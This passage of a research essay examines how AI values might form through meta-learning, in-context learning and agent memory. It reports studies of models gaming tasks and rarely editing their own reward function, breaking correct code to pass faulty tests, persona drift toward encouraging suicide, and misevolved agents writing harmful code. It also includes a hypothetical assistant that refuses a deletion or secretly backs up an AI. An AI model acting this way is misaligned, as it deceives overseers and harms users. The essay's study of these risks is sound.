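where h is the history of a learner's life under reward r, and the average E runs over many lives in many environments. A reward that copies fitness is always among the candidates, so the winner can't do worse than the copy. It does better when the learner has some limitation that a different reward can make up for. If learners lived long enough, in a stable world and with good enough senses and learning methods, a copy of fitness would do.

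The learner in a second experiment has a more serious limitation. A simulated bird lives in a grid with three corridors, one of which has a worm at the end. Whenever the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor, where the bird can't see it. The bird plans ahead using a learned model, but the model can't record where the bird has already looked, so it keeps predicting food where the bird has eaten before.

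Singh and colleagues gave each bird 10,000 steps. Birds rewarded only for eating got stuck and averaged 1.09 worms, while birds that moved at random averaged 60.5. Birds with the best reward averaged 408.7. That reward gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to doing something the bird hadn't done recently in that spot.

These weights suit a world in which the worms move. If the worms began to appear at the end of the same corridor every time, a bird rewarded only for eating would do very well by staying there. A bird with the best reward would get 0.147 for each worm and close to 0.989 for almost any move it hadn't made lately, so it would presumably keep visiting the empty corridors. Its learning would work as well as before, but novelty would no longer lead to food.

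A reward that differs from the aim can also help when conditions change, if the search tested rewards under changes of that kind. In another experiment by Singh and colleagues, food appeared inside boxes, but only in the second half of each 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 rewards penalized a hungry learner slightly less when a box was half open (−0.01) than when none was (−0.05). Learners with this reward therefore spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, which the researchers compare to play, and were ready to eat as soon as the food arrived. Learners whose reward copied fitness had to find out at that point that opening boxes led to food.

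A limited learner may do well in the environment that shaped its reward only if that reward differs from the outer search's aim, so a gap between the two doesn't mean the search has failed.

### Networks that learn with frozen weights

In 2016 two research groups, led by Yan Duan and Jane Wang, independently used meta-reinforcement learning to train networks that kept learning after their weights stopped changing. In this method, a network works through many short tasks from the same family. At each step its input includes its last action and the reward that followed. The network is recurrent, meaning that some of its internal activity carries over to the next step, so it can keep track of what has worked.

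The outer loop adjusts the weights so that the network collects more reward over a whole task. The researchers then freeze the weights. The network still improves with practice on a new task from the same family, but only its activity changes. In-context learning in language models is similar, although nobody has to set up a family of reward tasks to produce it.

*Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* describes such a network playing a game on a board of 49 hidden tiles. Revealing a red tile earns 1 point, a blue tile loses 1, and the last red tile earns 10. The network has to find where the red tiles are on each board, but revealing them earns points on every board. Training can therefore build a preference for red into the weights, and the network needs to learn only the layout during play.

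If someone swapped the colours' point values after training, so that blue tiles earned points and red ones lost them, the frozen network might well go on choosing red, because it had never had to find out which colour earned points. If the good colour had varied from board to board in training, the network would have had to learn how to find out, and its preference would then form during play. Whether a preference forms in the outer process or later thus depends partly on what varied in training. In the hungry-thirsty experiment, too, the reward captured what all the environments shared, and each learner found out what was particular to its own environment.

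In 2018 Wang and colleagues proposed that something similar happens in the brain, where dopamine slowly trains the connections of the prefrontal cortex and the activity of the trained network then carries out a faster kind of learning. If they are right, people have both an outer and an inner learning process within one lifetime, in addition to evolution.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues examined whether training could also produce a goal that nobody wrote down. They call a trained network a learned optimiser, or mesa-optimiser, if it searches internally for plans or actions that do well by some objective of its own. That objective may agree with the training objective on every training example but differ from it elsewhere. It would also be harder to read than the four numbers in the hungry-thirsty table, because it would be somewhere in a large set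 of weights.

Learned optimisation often comes up with the evolution analogy, but it doesn't require learning after release. A network with frozen weights could plan toward the wrong goal from its first day in use. This would be a serious failure, but the goal would have formed during training, which is the outer process.

### When a search writes the learning rule

In the experiments with evolved and searched rewards, people still wrote the learning algorithm. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms (2020)* was the first attempt to find a complete update rule by search, including what a learner predicts and how it learns from its predictions. The search ran on simple tasks such as grid worlds, and the rule it found also worked on Atari video games.

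In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues took this much further. Their rule is a neural network, called a meta-network, that starts out random. Many agents, each in its own environment, use it to update their behaviour. The researchers then estimate how a small change to the meta-network would affect the agents' performance, and adjust the meta-network in the direction that improves it. After many rounds, they freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents.

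A rule that researchers discovered on 57 Atari games also worked well in other environments, even when the agents' observations and available actions were very different. It matched or beat the best existing algorithms across several hard benchmarks, and it improved as the researchers added more varied environments. The agents also made predictions whose meaning nobody had specified. Some anticipated large rewards, and others anticipated how varied the agent's future actions would be.

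This counts against Byrnes's doubts about automated search, since a search did a substantial share of the design work. But people still built the agents and chose the environments, and therefore the rewards. The search found a better way to learn from a game's score but did not replace the score. So the gap between aim and reward is smaller in these systems than in the hungry-thirsty learner, although an agent's updates follow the meta-network's output, which is based on the score and could be a poor guide in an unfamiliar game.

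*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) is a small test of this. Gaspard used the same method, but discovered the rule on sixteen games whose workings and rewards came from random neural networks. He then froze the rule and used it to train new agents. On all 26 games he tried, these agents did better than agents trained with the random starting version of the rule. On four random games outside the original sixteen, the new agents closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN, a standard human-designed algorithm.

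The rule was less dependable on six games made by people, averaging below DQN on all six. In *Space Invaders*, three of the five new agents scored between 271 and 284, close to DQN's average of 297. The other two scored 19 and 34, below the average of 150 for agents with the untrained rule. All five used the same rule and differed only in their random starts and what happened to them afterwards. Gaspard made only one discovery run, on a far smaller budget than Oh and colleagues had, and thinks that too little training, too little variety in the games or both could explain the shortfall.

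*Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) combines learning agents with a simplified evolutionary process, so that people don't have to write the rewards. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that hardly anyone had compared ways of searching for a learning algorithm.

### From blank learners to language models

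Almost all of these learners start with very little. In the hungry-thirsty experiment, each one began with random estimates, between −0.001 and 0.001, of how much reward its moves would bring, so its preferences had to come from the reward. A released language model already has concepts, habits and perhaps values from its training, and a learning signal after deployment would have to change these. The experiments don't show whether that would be much harder than teaching a learner that starts with almost nothing, or easy if the signal is persistent.

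The reasons for using a substitute reward are different too. The hungry-thirsty learner needed a thirst penalty because it was slow to connect a drink with later meals. The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, argue that an agent who fully understood how the world works would do best by valuing descendants directly. Valuing eating and sex helps only when the agent lacks that understanding. By this argument, a model that already understands honesty needs a crude stand-in for it less.

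Developers may use stand-ins anyway, because star ratings are easier to count than honest answers. They may also skip step 3 of the procedure, in which Singh and colleagues tested each reward by the fitness it produced over whole lives. Natural selection did something similar over many generations. A bakery owner who lets an assistant learn from customer ratings usually hasn't tested the reward this way. In this respect, the assistant's reward could be a worse guide to its developer's aim than sweetness was to good nutrition on the savannah.

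These results don't require an enormous amount of inner learning. A hungry-thirsty learner updates itself 75,000 times in its life, about 1/16,000 of Pope's 1.2 billion brain updates per generation. Its best reward still differs from fitness. In Gaspard's experiment, the outer loop kept adjusting the rule while the agents were learning from it, so there were even fewer inner updates per outer update.

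The outer search in these experiments selects rewards by how well they score, without information about why. If two rewards score equally well, it has no basis for choosing the one that would also work in a new environment. In most AI development, by contrast, developers can read what a model wrote, ask it questions and put it in situations designed to separate two explanations of its behaviour. A company that compared versions of its assistant only by sales figures would give up this advantage and run the same kind of search as Singh and colleagues.

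The learners accumulate what they learn during their lives, but it is lost when their lives end. Ackley and Littman's creatures passed on the weights they were born with, unchanged by experience. In the other experiments, only the reward, the trained weights or the learning rule carried over to new learners. No learner in these experiments teaches another the way the grandmother taught the baker, so the experiments can't show what happens when learned preferences pass from one learner to the next.

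## Learning within a session while the weights stay frozen

Several writers have proposed that in-context learning, which leaves a model's weights unchanged, is the AI counterpart of learning during a human lifetime. If they are right, two-level value formation could already be happening in ordinary conversations.

### Training as evolution, a session as a lifetime

In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Buckman likens gradient descent to human evolution and in-context learning to human learning. He thinks this explains why training looks so unlike the way people learn. Training takes far more text than any child hears, but a model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its context, much as a person can. Buckman also thinks that evolution suffers from catastrophic forgetting, as neural networks do. One of his readers gave the example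 of our ancestors losing the ability to breathe underwater after they moved onto land.

*A learned agent is not the same as a learning agent*, an essay about ChatGPT, draws the same parallel. On this view, ChatGPT's knowledge that Lincoln was a US president is like a child's instinct to pull a hand away from a hot oven, and ChatGPT has learned in its own life only what the user has told it since the conversation began. The author withdrew most of this after a commenter objected that almost everything people know comes from their own experience, which makes a model's context more like short-term memory. The author then asked whether anything turns this short-term memory into long-term memory. A model with frozen weights and no saved notes has no mechanism for doing so.

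Buckman himself mentions two weaknesses in the analogy. Models have more weights than human DNA has letters, and a model at the start of a session is far more capable than a newborn. The first weakness is easy to quantify. Take a model with 175 billion weights, the size of GPT-3. At 16 bits each, they take up

1.75 × 10¹¹ × 16 = 2.8 × 10¹² bits,

about 470 times what the human genome can hold. A session holds much less. If the model's vocabulary has about 130,000 tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits, so even a session of two million tokens contains at most 3.4 × 10⁷ bits, about 1/80,000 of what the weights can store. In people the proportions are the other way round, because the brain's connections hold far more than the genome. (A session also produces a great deal of activity inside the model, but the model computes all of it from the text and the weights.)

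These figures measure storage, but a small amount of text can still change behaviour a lot. A commenter in a related debate, who had often used the same parallel, called such analogies loose but not baseless, which seems fair. In both cases a slow process sets up a learner, and a faster one then adapts the learner to its surroundings without altering what it inherited. But we can't tell from this similarity whether the faster process forms values.

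### What the context does inside the model

Most language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens. Feedforward layers then process each token separately, using fixed weights.

In 2022, Dai, Sun and colleagues argued in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* that attention has the same mathematical form as gradient descent, and that in-context learning is therefore a kind of implicit fine-tuning. Around the same time, two other groups, led by Ekin Akyürek and Johannes von Oswald, showed that a transformer with suitably chosen weights can carry out gradient descent on the examples in its context.

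Suppose the bakery assistant allows 4 minutes per kilometre, and its context reports two deliveries, one of 2 km that took 12 minutes and one of 3 km that took 18. It would have predicted 8 and 12 minutes, so its errors are 4 and 6. Gradient descent multiplies each error by the distance, averages the results, and moves the estimate a little in that direction. With a step size of 0.1, the new rate is

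4 + 0.1 × (4 × 2 + 6 × 3) / 2 = 5.3 minutes per km.

For a customer 5 km away, the prediction rises from 20 minutes to 26.5. A simplified attention layer can get the same answer and leave the rate at 4. For each past delivery, it multiplies the error by the old distance and by the new one, and it adds the average to the original prediction:

20 + 0.1 × (4 × 2 × 5 + 6 × 3 × 5) / 2 = 26.5 minutes.

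Each past delivery contributes its error, weighted by the product of the two distances. The model has in effect taken a learning step, but only for this one prediction.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved something more general. Let **a** be the attention layer's output for some token without the context, **δ** the difference the context makes, and W the weights of the next layer. With the context, the next layer computes W(**a** + **δ**). It would produce exactly the same numbers without the context if its weights changed by

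ΔW = (W**δ**)**a**ᵀ / ‖**a**‖²,

because ΔW**a** = W**δ**. The model never computes this change, and its real weights stay as they were. The change also differs from one token to the next, so in general no single new set of weights would reproduce exactly what a session has taught the model. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, extended the proof to the kind of block that Google's Gemma models use. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended it to every position in the text and to later layers, and checked it on small regression tasks.

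The proof doesn't show that every session trains the model, because it applies to any text, and even to a network with random weights, which hasn't learned anything. Dherin and colleagues also point out that any series of weight changes can be written as gradient descent on some suitably chosen objective. Their experiments are better evidence of learning. In small transformers trained on linear regression, the implicit changes reduced errors in much the same way as fine-tuning on the same examples, and the two kinds of change pointed in similar directions.

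Researchers dispute whether large language models learn like this. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that the early demonstrations used either weights chosen by hand or models trained specifically to learn from examples. For a model the size of LLaMA-7B, von Oswald's construction would require more than 99.99% of the numbers in some weight matrices to be zero, and the real model has far fewer zeros. Shen and colleagues also gave LLaMA-7B the same eight examples in ten different orders, and its predictions changed with the order. Ordinary gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order makes no difference. This counts against the claim that in-context learning and ordinary gradient descent are the same algorithm, but not against the later proof, because the implied weight change can also depend on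 the order. According to the survey *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), it is still debated whether each layer performs one step of gradient descent.

There is more direct evidence from larger models about what examples do. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, split the output of each attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer, into two parts:

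**u** = w**u**′ + **b**.

Here **u**′ is the output without the examples, w is the share of attention that stays on the rest of the text, and **b** is what the head retrieves from the examples. Xiong and colleagues averaged w and **b** over a set of inputs, then applied these averages to new inputs with no examples in the context. In four Qwen3 and Llama models, this recovered a substantial part of the examples' benefit. Only a few places in the network mattered, and these differed from task to task. Xiong and colleagues say the mechanism is still not fully understood.

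The most important open issue for values is how much of a model's adaptation within a session is learning and how much is recall. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) distinguishes between a model recognising a task from training and retrieving the behaviour it learned for it, and a model solving a task outside the range it trained on. If the model only retrieves, a session can bring out tendencies left by training, including ones the developer never wanted, but can't create new ones.

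### Speed, new domains and compute

Pope uses "human learning" to mean the process that changes the brain's connections, and he compares this to training, so a human lifetime doesn't correspond to a session in his comparison. He explicitly sets aside what he calls human "in-context learning", which would presumably include following a new recipe with the brain one already has.

A commenter on Pope's essay said that in-context learning is much faster than training. Pope doubted this and guessed that the two are within a factor of ten of each other. Prompting is convenient because its effect shows immediately, but he cited evidence that fine-tuning on a few examples can work better and take less compute. He also thought that prompting works best in situations like those the model has already seen. For example, a model trained only on text can classify images if its prompt contains examples,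 but it does so very badly, and further training can make it good at the task. In his view, a session only samples from a probability distribution that training has fixed, so learning within it is unlikely to get far in new domains.

This is more convincing for a model that works only from its own text than for one that uses tools. The bakery assistant's context also contains customers' replies, web pages and error messages, which the model didn't generate. These can't change its weights, but it can learn from them that it was wrong. In any case, an assistant can acquire a bad value without entering a new domain. It already learned how to flatter people in training, so it would only need to do it more.

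Another argument is about compute, the amount of calculation that learning uses. Human abilities grew rapidly once culture began to save some of the learning that used to be lost at death. According to this argument, AI would not make a similar jump. Saving every session would not produce a learning process much more powerful than training, because training uses far more compute than in-context learning.

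A single session involves far less text and compute than training. Alibaba reports that it trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, and a session of two million tokens is 1/18,000,000 of that. Training also takes roughly three times as much compute per token as reading, because it includes calculating how to adjust each weight. So for a model of the same size, the session uses about 1/54,000,000 of the compute used in training.

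The total for all sessions is another matter. Google said in October 2025 that it was processing more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month. That is

1.3 × 10¹⁵ / 3.6 × 10¹³ ≈ 36

times as much text as Qwen3's training run, or about 12 times the compute if the models were the same size. They are not, and Google's total includes a lot of routine work by small models, so this is only a rough comparison between two companies. Still, it is enough to show that a big provider's sessions together can involve more compute than a training run, which the argument assumed they wouldn't.

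The two answers differ because learning doesn't accumulate across sessions. A thousand copies of the bakery assistant may discover on Monday that a street is closed, and all thousand have to discover it again on Tuesday. Their total compute measures how much learning is wasted, but no single copy gets further than its own session allows. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, which restates Pope's argument, describes an arrangement in which each learner starts from scratch, learns for billions of steps and is then deleted. According to the argument, this would make a sudden leap inevitable once learners could build on one another's progress. Sessions also end in deletion, but they are much shorter and don't start from scratch.

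So there is a reserve, though it is probably much smaller than the one in human evolution. Pope assumed that culture saves one part in 10,000 of what people learn. The same fraction of Google's monthly tokens would be 130 billion tokens, or about 1/280 of the text in Qwen3's training run. Saving a much larger share could matter a lot, but many of those tokens contain nothing worth learning.

### Very long chains of reasoning

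Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. A commenter on Pope's essay asked whether extremely long chains on hard problems come close to meeting his three conditions for a human-style leap. Those conditions are a deliberately created inner learner with its own objective, vastly more inner than outer learning, and no supervision while that learner runs.

Another commenter replied that two differences remain. During training, a developer can reward or penalise the reasoning as well as the final answer, whereas evolution cannot encode what an animal perceived in its offspring's genes. The model also isn't wiped after each chain of reasoning, so it keeps the representation of human values it already had.

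The first difference may not help much in practice. It depends on reasoning that people can read, and the same commenter expected developers to eventually let models reason in internal numbers instead of English, which is unlikely to be the best medium for every problem. The commenter also thought that training on the reasoning was a bad idea. A common worry is that a model penalised for writing down a bad plan may learn to carry it out without writing it down. Developers, unlike evolution, can make this kind of correction, but they may have good reason not to. Once a model is in use, no training takes place while it reasons, although its developer can still monitor the reasoning and stop it.

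The exchange did not settle whether a lifetime corresponds to one chain or to all the chains in training. Suppose a developer updates the weights after every 1,000 chains of 50,000 tokens each. The model then writes 50 million tokens between updates, which is within a factor of 25 of the 1.2 billion brain updates that Pope counts per human generation. But the model can't see the other chains while it writes one, so in each chain it can build only on that chain's 50,000 tokens.

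### Can a session change what a model favours?

To show that a session had created a value, an experiment would have to find a new tendency that appeared in many situations and persisted after the conversation moved on to other topics. Most experiments so far test only some of these conditions.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models the same questions before and after a long task. In one version, pairs of models from different developers debated 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns. After ten rounds, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. Both models' actions, such as which tool they chose for a task that implied a moral position, changed in about 40% of cases.

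In another version, the models read up to 80,000 words by or about political figures, and nobody tried to persuade them. Grok 4 then changed 27.2% of its stated answers to 51 political survey questions, and 23.3% of its actions. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its stated answers after doing web research on the same subjects, which suggests that asking the questions twice has little effect on the answers by itself.

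Geng and colleagues tested whether the models had shifted simply because they learned relevant facts, by blanking out the sentences in each text that were closest to the survey topic. On a smaller set of questions, Grok 4 had shifted in 90% of cases after reading conservative texts, and it still did so with the 200 most relevant sentences missing. The researchers conclude that the overall framing matters more than particular information. But Grok 4 also shifted in 77% to 90% of cases when it read only the relevant sentences, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of framing and information very well. The researchers also measured the shifts immediately after the reading, so the results don't show a lasting change in the model's opinions.

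Post-training teaches a model to play a helpful character, usually called the Assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of three open models while they played up to 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard or a ghost. The biggest difference between the roles was how much they resembled the Assistant. The researchers subtracted the other roles' average activity from the Assistant's to get a scale of how far a model was from its usual character.

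They then ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with another AI playing the user. All three models stayed close to the Assistant during coding and writing tasks but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. A model that was further from the Assistant in one turn was more likely to comply with a harmful request in the next (correlations between 0.39 and 0.52). In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

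The conversations were probably bringing out characters the models had learned in pretraining, rather than wearing away good values. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in how Assistant-like the next reply was, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on where it was before. A value built up over the conversation ought to persist more from one reply to the next. The scale also works in versions of the models without post-training, where it separates helpful human characters, such as therapists and consultants, from more spiritual ones.

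A second study, *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026), supports this reading. The researchers trained a simple detector to tell true answers from false ones by the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. They then replayed a conversation in which an AI talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The model's accuracy fell from 77.8% to zero on questions about chakras, but only from 99% to 95% on general science questions. The detector now tended to class false answers about chakras as true.

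Gemma changed in this way without having taken part in the original conversation, so the change didn't depend on persuading it of anything. When it processed a scripted argument between two AIs about whether they were conscious, its representation of the facts flipped each time the speaker changed. A science-fiction story about a conscious AI had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing whichever role the conversation suggested, and hadn't changed its beliefs in any deeper sense.

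Afonin and colleagues reported in 2025 that harmful examples on one narrow subject, placed in a model's context, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Fine-tuning on narrow harmful data can do the same, an effect called emergent misalignment. Affecting behaviour across many subjects is part of what we would expect a value to do, but when the examples are only in the context, deleting them restores the model's original behaviour.

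The two effects may have different causes. Li, Dai and colleagues fine-tuned models on data such as bad medical advice (*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, 2026). The models gave more malicious answers to questions that were more similar to that data. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the average correlation between distance from the data and maliciousness was −0.73. The researchers found no such pattern when they used prompts to make a model adopt an evil persona. They didn't run this comparison with narrow harmful examples in context, which might resemble either fine-tuning or a prompted persona.

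In-context learning from rewards is the closest match to the reward-driven learners in the earlier experiments. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and Martinez (2024) had four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, attempt tasks repeatedly and reflect on the feedback. OpenAI had trained these models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but some found ways to score well without doing what the task intended, including ways they might not have tried at first. Within the session, this is better described as a strategy than as a value, since the model is adapting to whatever scores well on the current task. The researchers also trained GPT-4o-mini on high-scoring attempts from these sessions and found that this may make it more prone to gaming its tasks. In very rare cases, it edited its own reward function. A trick discovered in one session can therefore become a lasting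 tendency if a developer trains on the transcript.

*COBALT* (2026) examines a milder case. Models wrote programs and received feedback from tests, some of which were wrong. The models couldn't alter the tests, so when a test wrongly failed a correct program, they had to either keep the program or break it to pass. Even the latest models broke correct programs many times. This resembles the assistant that learns from misleading customer ratings, but a model might also change its program because it mistakenly believes the test is more reliable than its own work, a mistake people make too.

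### The five questions for a single session

A model starts a session with much better values and knowledge than a human has at birth. It already has whatever good values its training gave it, and the concepts it needs to understand what its developer wants. But it can also play many other characters, and the experiments on persona drift suggest that drifting into one of them is a more immediate danger than forming new values from scratch.

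The learning signal within a session is harder to identify. The baby and the hungry-thirsty learner have a fixed reward that strengthens some behaviours and not others. Instructions, examples, arguments and scores in a session can all change what the model does, and their influence depends on how the model learned to respond to text during training. The developer chooses some of the session's text, but users and websites supply much of the rest.

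The ratio of inner to outer learning depends on what we count. If each token is an inner step and each model release is an outer step, a two-million-token session has a ratio of two million to one, about 1/600 of Pope's figure for humans. If we count compute instead, the same session does only a tiny fraction of the learning that training did.

Correction is far easier than in the human case. Lu and colleagues showed that a developer can even intervene while the model is writing. At certain layers, they set a minimum for how Assistant-like the model's activity could be, and pushed the activity back up whenever it fell below:

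**h** ← **h** − **v** · min(⟨**h**, **v**⟩ − τ, 0),

where **h** is the activity, **v** is the direction of the Assistant, ⟨**h**, **v**⟩ is how far the activity points that way, and τ is the minimum. This cut harmful responses to prompts designed to change the model's persona by nearly 60%, without lowering its performance on four tests of ability. It helps only with changes that show up along this one direction, however, and Lampinen and colleagues found that what such directions mean can change during a conversation. A detector for ethical answers, for example, reversed after the user declared it "opposite day" and the model gave a few deliberately wrong answers. Ending the session is more reliable, because it removes everything the model has learned from the context, but it can't undo what the model has already told a customer.

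Learning accumulates within a session. In Geng and colleagues' persuasion experiments, the models' stated positions shifted mostly in the first few rounds, but their actions kept changing as the conversation got longer. The next session starts from the same weights, and nothing learned carries over unless the assistant saved it.

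## Agents that keep and share written memories

An agent that saves notes can carry what it learned on Monday into Tuesday's session, even though its weights stay frozen. If several copies read the same notes, one copy's experience can also change how the others behave.

### How a note reaches a later session

In Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents service, each agent can have a memory store, a set of text files that it reads and writes while it works. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced dreaming, a scheduled process that runs between sessions and reviews the store and the records of past sessions. It looks for recurring mistakes, routines that work and preferences that a team shares, and uses what it finds to rewrite the notes. According to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, one run can cover up to 100 past sessions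 and produces a new store, leaving the old one intact. The customer can review the changes first or let them take effect automatically.

Suppose the bakery assistant sends a cake to a school during lessons, and the school complains. The session log records the whole exchange, and the assistant adds a note about when that school accepts deliveries. That night, dreaming combines the note with similar ones about two other schools into a rule to deliver before half past eight. On Friday, another copy of the assistant, which has never dealt with any of the schools, takes an order from a nursery, reads the rule and offers an early slot.

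Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) divides memory into four layers: session logs, notes, organised knowledge such as a wiki, and the text that goes into the model's context. The model sees only the last layer without looking anything up, so a lesson stored elsewhere has no effect until something retrieves it. Some systems load a short file every time, while others search for the entries most similar to the current request. Both methods can fail. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes an agent that had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle, but its software picked six entries before it received each task. The right rule reached the model on only 40 of 154 occasions.

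*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes three ways of deciding which memories an agent keeps. A fixed rule might save every conversation that got five stars. A language model can read the conversation and judge what is worth saving, as Claude does. Or a developer can train a memory policy on how well later tasks go. A fixed rule or a trained policy works more like reward circuitry, because it keeps whatever was associated with success, while a language model could judge that a trick was bad even though it succeeded.

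Models have become more selective about what they write down. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026), a Hungarian account of Anthropic's research, describes a test in which two models each played the video game *Pokémon Red* for about 10,000 steps, with a folder for notes. Sonnet 3.7, an older model, wrote nearly a million characters in 413 files and won one badge. At one point it spent 17 steps creating and deleting files without making a move in the game. Fable 5, released in June 2026, wrote about 43,000 characters in ten files and won four badges. It saved strategies and rules it had tested, and left out anything it could read off the screen. Thomas points out in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon* that each model played only one game. Fable 5 is also presumably a better player, regardless of its notes.

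A wrong note can keep misleading an agent. In a later part of the game, Claude recorded that a building stood on the east side of a mountain when it stood on the west. Each time Claude left the building, it believed it had already crossed the mountain. It fell off the same ledge three times and then walked back to the previous town. When the researchers ran dreaming on the same notes, the model compared them with the session log and corrected the mistake. With the corrected notes, it reached the next city in just under 2,000 steps.

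### How much agents learn from their notes

Memory helps on some tasks. IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明*, a Chinese summary of Anthropic's research, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.838 with memory and 0.655 without it on a series of questions about databases. But memory can hurt when facts change. Bronsdon's *The State of Agent Memory* (2026) describes a study in which, after such a change, an agent that only ever added to its notes scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31.

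Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, tested what happens when the job itself changes. Their agents, all using Gemini 3.6 Flash with frozen weights, worked through blocks of 50 tasks of one kind, then 50 of another. After each task they learned only whether they had succeeded, and nobody told them when the kind of task changed. The researchers compared three methods on four such series. The figures are averages in percentage points, from a starting accuracy of 62%:

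| Method | What it changes | Gain right after practice | Loss on other kinds of task | Gain at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | Adds notes and retrieves the most similar one | 3.3 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| GEPA | Rewrites one shared set of instructions | 6.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Meta-Harness | Rewrites instructions, notes and the program around the model | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

These gains are small, and the method that learned the most also disrupted earlier learning the most. In one series, the first 50 requests lacked a necessary detail, so the agent needed to ask the user for it. It rarely asked before practice, and practice with GEPA raised the share of cases in which it did to 29.8%. The next 50 requests were complete, and the agent was penalised for unnecessary questions. Afterwards it asked in only 11.2% of the cases where it should have. Keeping separate notes, as ReasoningBank does,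 didn't solve the problem, because the two kinds of request were worded so similarly that by the end it retrieved a note about the wrong kind 52% of the time.

So far, learned tendencies in these systems are much less durable than the baker's love of baking, which she wouldn't lose after fifty days in an office. But the study also found that narrow lessons affect unrelated work. After practising database queries, agents under GEPA and Meta-Harness had instructions to explore and verify, and they looked things up when they should have asked the user. Such carryover is at least a step toward a tendency across many situations.

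### An old value with a new belief

Herd (2025) argues in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* that an agent's goals can effectively change while its trained values stay the same. How people act on their values depends on their beliefs about the world. Herd's example is a child who becomes a vegetarian after finding out that meat comes from killing animals, though she may have cared about animals all along.

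His example for AI is an agent that trained to be helpful, harmless and honest toward people, and then concludes that some AIs are people. In the bakery it might go like this:

1. Training gives the assistant a strong aversion to harming people. When the bakery installs it, the assistant takes "people" to mean humans.
2. A customer argues with it for an hour about whether AI systems can suffer. The assistant comes to think that they might count as people, and saves this conclusion.
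3. Later sessions load the note along with the delivery rules.
4. The owner asks the assistant to delete an old ordering agent that the bakery no longer uses.
5. The assistant refuses, or makes a secret backup first.

We can put invented numbers on this. Suppose the assistant gives a value of 5 to carrying out the request and −100 to harming a person, and *p* is the probability it assigns to the old agent being a person. The net value of deleting it is

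5 − 100*p*.

At *p* = 0.01 this is 4, and the assistant deletes the old agent. With the note in its context, *p* might be 0.2, which gives −15, and the assistant refuses. The 5 and the −100 came from training and did not change.

By the definitions used here, the assistant has acquired a belief rather than a value, and deleting the note should undo the change. The difference may not matter much to the owner, because an assistant that protects other AIs at the bakery, the florist's and the tax office behaves as if it had a new value. The assistant is applying a value its developer chose to something the developer didn't have in mind. This differs from the human route, in which the baker's reward circuitry built a value that her genes never specified.

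Herd accepts that most of what an agent learns, such as where to file a report, only makes it better at its job. It is hard to block the few conclusions that redirect the agent's values while keeping the rest, since the same reasoning produces both. In April 2025, he thought agents weren't yet competent enough to manage their own memories, but Anthropic's agents now do so routinely. Herd also suggested letting agents form new beliefs in simple text worlds and watching what happened to their values, which would test his argument more directly than most existing experiments do.

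### A refund that earned a high rating

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for harm from ordinary learning, without an attacker. In one experiment, a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B fixed software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had worked. Before this, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the strategies in its context, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. For the remaining quarter of requests, the agent presumably tried to write the code and failed.

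This experiment measured rule-following. After learning to complete coding tasks, the agent became less likely to apply a rule against completing some of them. We also can't tell from a before-and-after comparison whether the strategies' content mattered or whether any long text about getting code to work would have had a similar effect.

A second experiment used 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. For each case, the researchers wrote a history in which a certain kind of action had been well received, then gave the model a new request that called for something else. In one medical case, reassurance had worked in the past, but the new patient had been shot. Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Across seven models, an average of 71.8% of responses favored what had succeeded before at the expense of the user or the business, compared with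 none when the models had no histories.

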